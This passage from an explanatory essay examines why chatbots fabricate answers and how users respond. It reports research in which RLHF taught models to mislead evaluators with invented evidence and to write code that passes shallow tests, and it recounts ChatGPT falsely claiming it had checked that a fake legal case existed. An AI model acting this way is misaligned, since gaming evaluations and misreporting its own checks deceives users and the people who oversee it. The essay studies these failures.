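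This is the best experimental support for the argument about imitating someone whose knowledge differs from the model's. It also suggests that the damage depends on how long training lasts, since the problem appeared as the model memorized the new facts. The copy of InstructGPT that went on to reinforcement learning saw its written examples only twice, which may have limited the effect. OpenAI did not say how many times ChatGPT saw its examples. A training set made up entirely of short factual questions also exposes a model to the problem much more than OpenAI's mixture of stories, summaries and conversations.

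### Making wrong answers more convincing

If post-training makes wrong answers harder to spot, raters will approve more of them, and the next round of training will reward guessing even more. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) tested the first half of that feedback loop with human evaluators. Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained two small open models of about seven billion parameters each. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Evaluators judged 250 questions per task, with three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, without knowing whether the answer came from before or after RLHF.

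| Task and source of the reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading; people's judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading; general votes on chatbot answers | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming; passing two easy tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The columns for wrong answers include only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. With the reward based on people's judgments of similar arguments, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after RLHF, up from 42.9% and worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

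We can put these numbers into the scoring example from the previous section, where a rater gives 1 point to any answer that seems right and 0.5 to "I don't know", and the model has a 20% chance of being right. If raters approve 41% of wrong answers, guessing scores 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.41 = 0.53, about the same as declining. If they approve 65.1%, guessing scores 0.72. Training that at first barely favored guessing over declining would by then strongly favor it.

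The evaluators' comments and the models' answers show how this happened. The reading model made up evidence both before and after training, but before training the evidence was more often irrelevant or contradicted the option the model chose. In one case the trained model supported a wrong answer about scientific publishing with fabricated economic statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The programming model learned to write code that passed the tests people tend to try. One program it wrote after training passed every test an evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The version from before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

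Several features of the design could exaggerate the effect. The programming reward was a stand-in for human judgment. It was based on the two or three simple tests that evaluators typically wrote per program, so the training rewarded programs for passing the same shallow checks that people would later apply. Still, the reward correlated with evaluators' judgments at 0.59, nearly as well as the evaluators correlated with each other (0.63). The time limits also matter, because people with an hour per program would surely miss fewer errors. But the evaluators put no less effort into checking the trained model's programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

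As a control, Wen and colleagues repeated the reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers, judged by the answer key or the full set of tests, and had people evaluate the results on 160 of the questions. This time accuracy improved, while approval rose only a little or fell. Evaluators were fooled much less than after training on the imperfect reward. On the reading task, the reward did not favor persuasive arguments, and people often marked themselves unsure. Both runs used the same algorithm, which suggests that the imperfect reward caused the problem.

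Neither model had the option of saying "I don't know", so the experiment measured persuasion and didn't directly test abstention. It also doesn't show that RLHF made ChatGPT more persuasive. The programmers in the study by Kabir and colleagues missed 39% of ChatGPT's wrong answers, but they didn't see answers from the same model before its reinforcement stage. However, ChatGPT's reward, like the one in the experiment, came from people's opinions about which answer was better.

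### Training that rewards declining

Later models show that post-training can also teach a model to decline questions. In OpenAI's 2025 comparison on SimpleQA, the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the questions and still answered 22% of all questions correctly, compared with 24% for o4-mini. If o4-mini had declined as many questions at random, it would have answered only about 12% correctly, so gpt-5-thinking-mini must have had some ability to tell which questions it could answer.

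This is strong evidence that guessing isn't built into language models, but only weak evidence about which part of training explains the difference between the two models. They may differ in pretraining data and size as well as in how OpenAI rewarded them. SimpleQA also consists of short questions with a single answer, so it doesn't test whether the newer model leaves doubtful dates out of a long biography.

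*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) isolates the effect of the reward in a controlled experiment. The researchers gave a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and c points, between 0 and 1, for saying "I don't know". Goldberg had proposed a similar scheme in 2023 and correctly warned that it would be hard to get right.

The first experiment used a small program that had to find its way through a maze within 50 steps, or could retreat to a safe square that was easy to reach. When retreating earned 0.4 points, two standard training algorithms soon produced a program that retreated every time and never solved another maze. When it earned 0.1 points, one of them produced a program that almost never retreated. Useful behavior appeared only in a narrow range of rewards in between.

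The explanation is in how strongly training pulls a model back once it has settled into a habit. Write p_S, p_F and p_E for the probabilities of success, fallback and error. The standard method maximizes the expected reward:

p_S + c × p_F

Suppose c is 0.8 and the model has drifted to p_S = 0.01, p_F = 0.98 and p_E = 0.01. Each update changes the model's score for an outcome roughly in proportion to how often the outcome occurs, and success now occurs once in 100 attempts. In a model with just these three options, the push toward success works out at about 0.01 × (1 − 0.01 − 0.784) = 0.002, which is next to nothing. Arora and colleagues replaced the objective with one based on logarithms:

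(1 − c) × log p_S + c × log(1 − p_E)

The logarithm of a probability falls steeply as the probability nears zero, so a model that has nearly stopped succeeding gets a large push to try again. In the same example, the push is about 0.2 × 0.99 = 0.198, nearly a hundred times stronger. The second term penalizes errors, and c sets the balance between the two terms.

They then trained small base models from the Qwen3 family on mathematics problems, with an added line telling the model how cautious to be. At the highest setting, the line was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." On AIME, a difficult American high-school competition, this setting cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered right answers by 3.1 percentage points. At most 20.9% of answers were right to begin with, so the cautious model must have declined at least 73% of the problems. If it had declined that many at random, it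 would have answered fewer than 6% of the problems correctly, compared with as many as 17.8%.

The models' written reasoning changed accordingly. A model with ordinary training, short of time on a geometry problem, wrote that it would guess 1. A model with the new training, stuck on a counting problem, wrote that it was not confident of solving it and answered "I don't know". No one had labeled any problem as too hard, so the model had to learn which ones were from its own failures during training.

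Arora and colleagues could do this because a program can check a mathematics answer against the key. In 2022, OpenAI's trainers had no such check for most of what people asked ChatGPT, and if evaluators approved 65% of wrong answers, the same scheme would reward guessing. Small mathematical models also have only one task, unlike a general chatbot, so a question about an obscure dissertation would be a harder test of whether the caution carries over.

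## Whether users learned to distrust ChatGPT

If a model almost never indicates that it doesn't know something, its users have to question its answers themselves. OpenAI told them to do so from the beginning, and within a few years many people told pollsters that they distrusted AI. They also used it more each year, and some lawyers and scientists kept submitting documents that cited sources a chatbot had made up.

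### The warnings

In December 2022, OpenAI's Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that ChatGPT was "incredibly limited" but "good enough at some things to create a misleading impression of greatness", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI founder warns against ChatGPT use for important matters*. He said that relying on ChatGPT for anything important was a mistake, and that it was great for creative inspiration but not for reliable answers to factual questions.

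The warnings in ChatGPT itself were milder. Its opening screen listed three examples, three capabilities and three limitations, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Should Companies Communicate the Risks of Large Language Models to Users*. One limitation was that the system "may occasionally generate incorrect information". OpenAI had described GPT-4's risks in much more detail in a 60-page document, which few ordinary users would have read. By May 2023 a line at the foot of every page also warned that ChatGPT might give inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

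"Occasionally" understated how often ChatGPT made things up on some tasks. In the audits of April 2023, GPT-3.5 invented about half of its references. Librarians, who dealt with the invented references, gave narrower and more useful advice. In *ChatGPT and Fake Citations* (2023), Hannah Rozear and Sarah Park of Duke University told students not to ask ChatGPT for a list of sources on a topic.

On 30 May 2023, after news broke that an American lawyer had cited invented cases in a court filing, James Vincent criticized ChatGPT's warning notice in The Verge's *OpenAI isn’t doing enough to make ChatGPT’s limitations clear*. He wrote that the same sentence would also be more or less true of Wikipedia, Google or the front page of The New York Times. People used ChatGPT as a search engine, he argued, but it blended everything into one cheerful reply instead of showing links that invite a reader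 to look further. When he asked it for ten books on measurement, a subject he knew a little about, it made up two. He wanted it to caution people whenever they asked for citations.

Others replied that users had been warned and that the lawyer should have read the notice. This is a reasonable point about blame, and Vincent agreed that the lawyer deserved plenty of it, but it doesn't show that the notice worked. Willison (2023), in *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, argued that the notice's wording suggested occasional mistakes, whereas ChatGPT would also invent new details to defend a false statement. OpenAI had trained the model to add cautions to its replies, but Willison often got the caution on one attempt and not on the next.

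He proposed a separate program that would recognize risky requests and display a warning outside the reply. He guessed that it would need hundreds of warnings and another language model to choose among them. The programmer Max Woolf built a prototype and asked it about "Max v. Woolf", a made-up case. The program warned that ChatGPT was very likely to invent cases, and ChatGPT then described a British plagiarism suit that ended in damages and a public apology.

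By 27 July 2023 Anthropic's chatbot Claude had a similar feature. When Willison asked it to summarize a web page that did not exist, the interface displayed a notice that Claude couldn't visit links and that the response might contain hallucination, followed by a made-up summary. Warnings like these reach people at the right moment, but the fabrication can still mislead anyone who skips the notice or reads the text after it has been copied elsewhere.

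OpenAI's current advice is much more specific. *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?* lists fabricated quotes, studies and citations among the possible errors, states that "Confidence isn't reliability", and recommends treating a reply as a first draft. It also warns that ChatGPT cannot reliably tell whether it wrote a given text. In May 2023, a professor at Texas A&M University threatened to fail a class because ChatGPT had claimed that the students' essays were machine-written. The advice is on a help page, though, so it mostly reaches people who already suspect a problem.

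### What people told pollsters

Stack Overflow's annual survey of programmers has the longest series of answers about trust. Stack Overflow asked how much respondents trusted "the accuracy of the output from AI tools" in their work, on a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust". The question covers AI tools in general, but 83% of the programmers who used such tools in 2023 used ChatGPT, as did 82% of those who used ready-made assistants in 2025.

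| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Distrust their accuracy | Favorable view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | 27% | 77% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 30% | 72% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 46% | 60% |
| 2026 | Not comparable | New question | New question | 62% |

The 2023 figures come from Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023) and Wright (2023), in *Developers*. The 2024 figures come from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024). For 2025, the share using AI tools comes from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026), and the split between trust and distrust comes from ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

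In Stack Overflow's developer surveys, use of AI tools rose by 18 percentage points between 2023 and 2024, while trust in them stayed the same. Trust fell in 2025, when more than 49,000 people took part. The company's announcement, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), reported a fall from 40% to 29%. Those figures seem to count only people who "somewhat" trusted the tools, since adding the 3% or so who highly trusted them gives roughly the 43% and 33% in the table.

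Much of the drop may come from a change in who answered. In 2024, 60,907 people answered the question about use, and 61.8% of them, or about 37,600, were current users. The question about trust drew 37,302 answers, so Stack Overflow apparently put it only to current users. Suppose the company put the 2025 question to everyone, including the fifth of respondents who did not use AI. Suppose also that users' opinions had not changed at all since 2024, and that every non-user distrusted the tools. The results would then be:

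trust: 0.79 × 43% ≈ 34%

distrust: 0.79 × 30% + 21% ≈ 45%

Stack Overflow's 2025 survey reported that 33% of developers trusted the accuracy of AI tools and 46% distrusted it. Neither these figures nor the share with favorable views seems directly comparable with 2024, when the results seem to have covered only people who used AI or planned to. That group made up 84% of respondents in 2025. If 72% of them had favorable views, as in 2024, and no one else did, the overall share would be about 60%, which is the figure Stack Overflow reported.

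The assumption about non-users is extreme, because some of them must have been indifferent. Users therefore probably did lose some trust, but the published numbers are consistent with either a small loss or a large one. In its retrospective, Stack Overflow says that a neutral option introduced in 2025 redistributed students' answers, but this cannot be right, because 27% of respondents had already picked a neutral answer in 2024.

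There are also more ordinary reasons for caution. Respondents choose to take part, and Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that the question about use changed in 2025 from yes or no to how often. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the result. When it announced the drop in trust, the company said the data validated its vision of providing "trusted, human-verified knowledge".

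Surveys of the general public show the same combination of doubt and growing use. Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. More than half were unwilling to trust AI, according to the university's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The study covered AI in general, so some respondents might have been thinking of other software, such as programs that screen job applicants. In six countries that the Reuters Institute surveyed for its *Generative AI and News Report 2025*, the share of people using a generative AI tool every week rose from 18% to 34% in a year.

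Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 U.S. adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. About half used chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The size of the increase is approximate because the earlier question was worded differently and went only to people who had heard of chatbots. *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) reports that only 13% used chatbots to get news.

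Pew also asked non-users why they stayed away. According to Search Engine Journal, the most common reason was lack of interest (60%), followed by worry about personal information (54%) and distrust of chatbots' accuracy (45%). Non-users are about half of adults, so those who cited distrust are roughly 22% of adults. They have acted on their distrust, but many may never have tried a chatbot, in which case their distrust did not come from experience.

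### What people do with a doubtful answer

A person who distrusts AI in general may still believe a particular answer, so researchers have to observe people making decisions to find out whether they believe it.

In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from a fictional search engine that ran on a language model. The researchers varied whether and how the engine expressed doubt. When its answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...", participants had less confidence in it and agreed with it less often. They also got more questions right, seemingly because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. An impersonal phrase, "It's not clear, but...", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

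People do respond to doubt when it comes with the answer and in the first person, but ChatGPT almost never expressed doubt this way in its first months. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers et al., 2025) covers a situation closer to ChatGPT's default. Participants saw models' answers with the explanations the models normally give, and estimated how likely each answer was to be correct. They overestimated, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the extra length didn't improve accuracy. When the researchers rewrote the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, participants' estimates became more accurate and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

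Both experiments used questions with known answers, and the participants had nothing at stake beyond the study. They might have been more careful with questions about their own health or work, or less careful, since people in a study know that someone is judging their answers.

Together, the two results suggest why a permanent notice does so little. Suppose a chatbot gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and a user accepts 90% of answers without a warning and 50% of those with one. Suppose also that the chatbot can pick out the 40 answers it is least sure of, and that 25 of those are wrong.

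| Where the warning appears | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 63 | 27 |
| On all 100 answers | 35 | 15 |
| On the 40 doubtful answers | 57 | 17 |

The targeted warning prevents nearly as many errors as the blanket one, and the user loses six right answers instead of 28. Users will also stop paying attention to a blanket warning, such as OpenAI's footer, once they find that most flagged answers are fine, and the result is then the same as in the top row.

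### *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the Colombian airline Avianca, claiming he had been hurt on a flight, and Avianca asked the federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the suit. Mata's lawyers at Levidow, Levidow & Oberman needed earlier decisions that supported his case. Their research subscription gave them limited access to federal cases, so one of them, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT.

Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist, with quotations, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of court decisions about such filings. One was *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, which ChatGPT had attributed to a real federal appeals court and dated 2019.

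Schwartz had been suspicious enough to ask ChatGPT whether one of the cases, *Varghese*, was real. It said yes, and he asked for its source. Willison quotes a reply in which ChatGPT apologized for the earlier confusion, claimed to have double-checked, and said that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and could be found on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two main legal databases. ChatGPT had no access to either. Searching one of them would have answered Schwartz's question in about a minute.

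Avianca's lawyers and the judge then questioned the cases. Mata's lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written and which contained more invented citations.

On 22 June 2023 Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a combined $5,000 and ordered the lawyers and firm to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that the lawyers had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance and false and misleading statements to the Court". *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) quotes his remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'" The penalty was more for defending the original mistake after others had questioned it than for making it.

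Schwartz told the court that he had been "unaware of the possibility" that ChatGPT's content could be false. This is hard to reconcile with his asking ChatGPT whether a case was real. More likely, he knew that a citation might be wrong but did not realize that ChatGPT's assurance was just as unreliable. The footer warned that ChatGPT could make errors, but not that it could also be wrong when asked to check them.

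### The court cases since

Willison hoped at the time that the story would spread and "inoculate a lot of lawyers" against the same mistake. Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (Willison, 2025), he called this naive. By then Damien Charlotin, a researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, had started his database of such cases. He includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on material an AI made up, with a few exceptions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database therefore omits most fabrications that an opponent or clerk catches informally.

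The database held about 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, about 90% of them written that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) lists United Kingdom cases separately and reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October 2026. In April 2026 the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer whose briefs were full of inaccurate AI-generated citations (Melendez, *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, 2026).

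The quarterly figures for 2026 have fallen, however, from 462 cases to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. Some of this fall is probably due to the delay before Charlotin finds a decision. The database now has 944 cases from before 2026, over 200 more than it held when 2025 ended, so the additional decisions must have turned up later. The latest quarters will presumably grow in the same way. A decision also comes weeks or months after the filing it concerns.

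If the fall is real, it happened while lawyers were using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates (student employees) used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Charlotin mostly credits better models and tools. That fits the audits, in which recent versions with web search invented far fewer references than GPT-3.5. If he is right, filings could have improved even if users were no more careful.

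The earlier rise is also hard to interpret as a failure to learn. Hicks notes that most of the decisions involve people representing themselves. They may file only one lawsuit in their lives, and nobody they work with will have told them about *Mata*. If ten times as many people used chatbots for legal work, and each was half as likely to file a fabrication, the number of cases would still grow fivefold. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

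### Invented references in published work

Scientists are better placed than most people to catch a fabricated reference, since they know their literature and have editors and reviewers to check their work. *Confabulated references in the age of AI* (Fiorillo, 2026) collects cases in which all of these checks failed.

In March 2024 the journal *Environment and Planning E* published an article on wildlife disease policy with several nonexistent citations, one dated 2026. The lead author had taken accurate references from a master's thesis and used ChatGPT to format and update them, without telling the co-authors. ChatGPT replaced real sources with invented ones. The author had not asked for new sources, so a warning against asking ChatGPT for them would not have helped.

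In 2023, a professor reviewing a paper on community radio for a journal found a citation to a 2017 article attributed to her. She had published nothing on the subject since 2012. The journal rejected the paper, but another journal published it months later with few changes, then withdrew it after she complained.

The best-known case is a textbook, *Mastering Machine Learning*, which Springer Nature published in April 2025 and retracted that July because it cited works that did not exist. Its author and editors missed the false citations, although fabrication is one of the best-known faults of the technology the book covers. Fiorillo writes that two-thirds of the 46 references were nonexistent or seriously inaccurate, but Retraction Watch, which broke the story, had checked only 18 and found two-thirds of those faulty.

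Fiorillo's larger worry is that invented studies will enter the reviews doctors use to choose treatments. The cases in the editorial involve faulty reference lists, a less serious problem.

*GhostCite*, by Xu and colleagues, used a program to check 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from leading AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found invalid or fabricated references in 604 papers, or 1.07%, and the number of such papers rose by 81% in 2025. Some of the 604 date from before ChatGPT, and people also make mistakes when they copy references, so the overall share is weaker evidence about chatbots than the 2025 increase. The papers were written by researchers who study language models or computer security. They should know about fabrication better than most people, which suggests that knowing about it isn't enough to prevent it.

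### Whether people check, or only say they distrust

Much of this would make sense if people had learned to use AI freely and check what it gave them. Programmers describe themselves this way. For its *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), Stack Overflow replaced its old trust scale with a list of conditions, and 14,304 people answered. The most common choice, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output". Another 16% trusted AI for many tasks but not for important decisions, and 16% trusted it only for low-risk work. 7% trusted it for many tasks, including important decisions, and 12% did not trust it for most tasks.

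Stack Overflow adds up the first four groups and reports that 87% had some trust in AI, compared with 31% a year earlier. The comparison is meaningless because a respondent who "somewhat distrusted" AI in 2025 could choose "when I can easily verify" in 2026 without having changed their view. The new question is still better because it covers the conditions under which people act.

Surveys suggest that many people don't check AI output or references before relying on them. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the KPMG and Melbourne study, found that 66% of employees who used AI at work had relied on its output without evaluating its accuracy, and 56% had made mistakes in their work because of AI. Xu and colleagues surveyed researchers, and 41.5% of the 94 with valid responses said they copied references in a standard format without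 checking them. Among those who reviewed papers, 76.7% said they did not check references thoroughly. People tend to underreport carelessness, so the real figures may be higher.

The stated distrust can still be sincere. Pollsters ask people about AI as a whole, and it is easy to agree that AI makes mistakes. At work, the same people see one answer at a time, with a fluent explanation, and checking it uses up some of the time the tool was supposed to save. Even the programmers whom Kabir and colleagues asked to judge answers missed many of ChatGPT's errors.

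People might instead have learned which tasks are safe to use AI for. The 2026 usage figures seem at first to support this. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that among programmers who used AI to develop software, 67% used it to write code in areas they already knew and 61% to find bugs, but only 20% used it to deploy or run live systems. Programmers can spot errors most easily in code they know, while errors in a live system do the most damage.

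However, programmers worked this way from the start. In 2023, 83% of those using AI wrote code with it and 49% debugged with it. In 2024, only 4.5% used it for deployment and monitoring. The categories have changed since, but if that figure is even roughly comparable with the 20% in 2026, programmers have been using AI for riskier work, as they might if they judged the newer models more reliable.

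The closest thing to evidence that people learned to check ChatGPT's output comes from law. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, observed that fabrication in court filings now often took the form of false quotations and misstated law. This would happen if lawyers now search for a case to confirm it exists, which takes seconds, but don't read it to check the quotations. It would also happen if a model with web search found real cases and misquoted them, and the filings would look the same either way.
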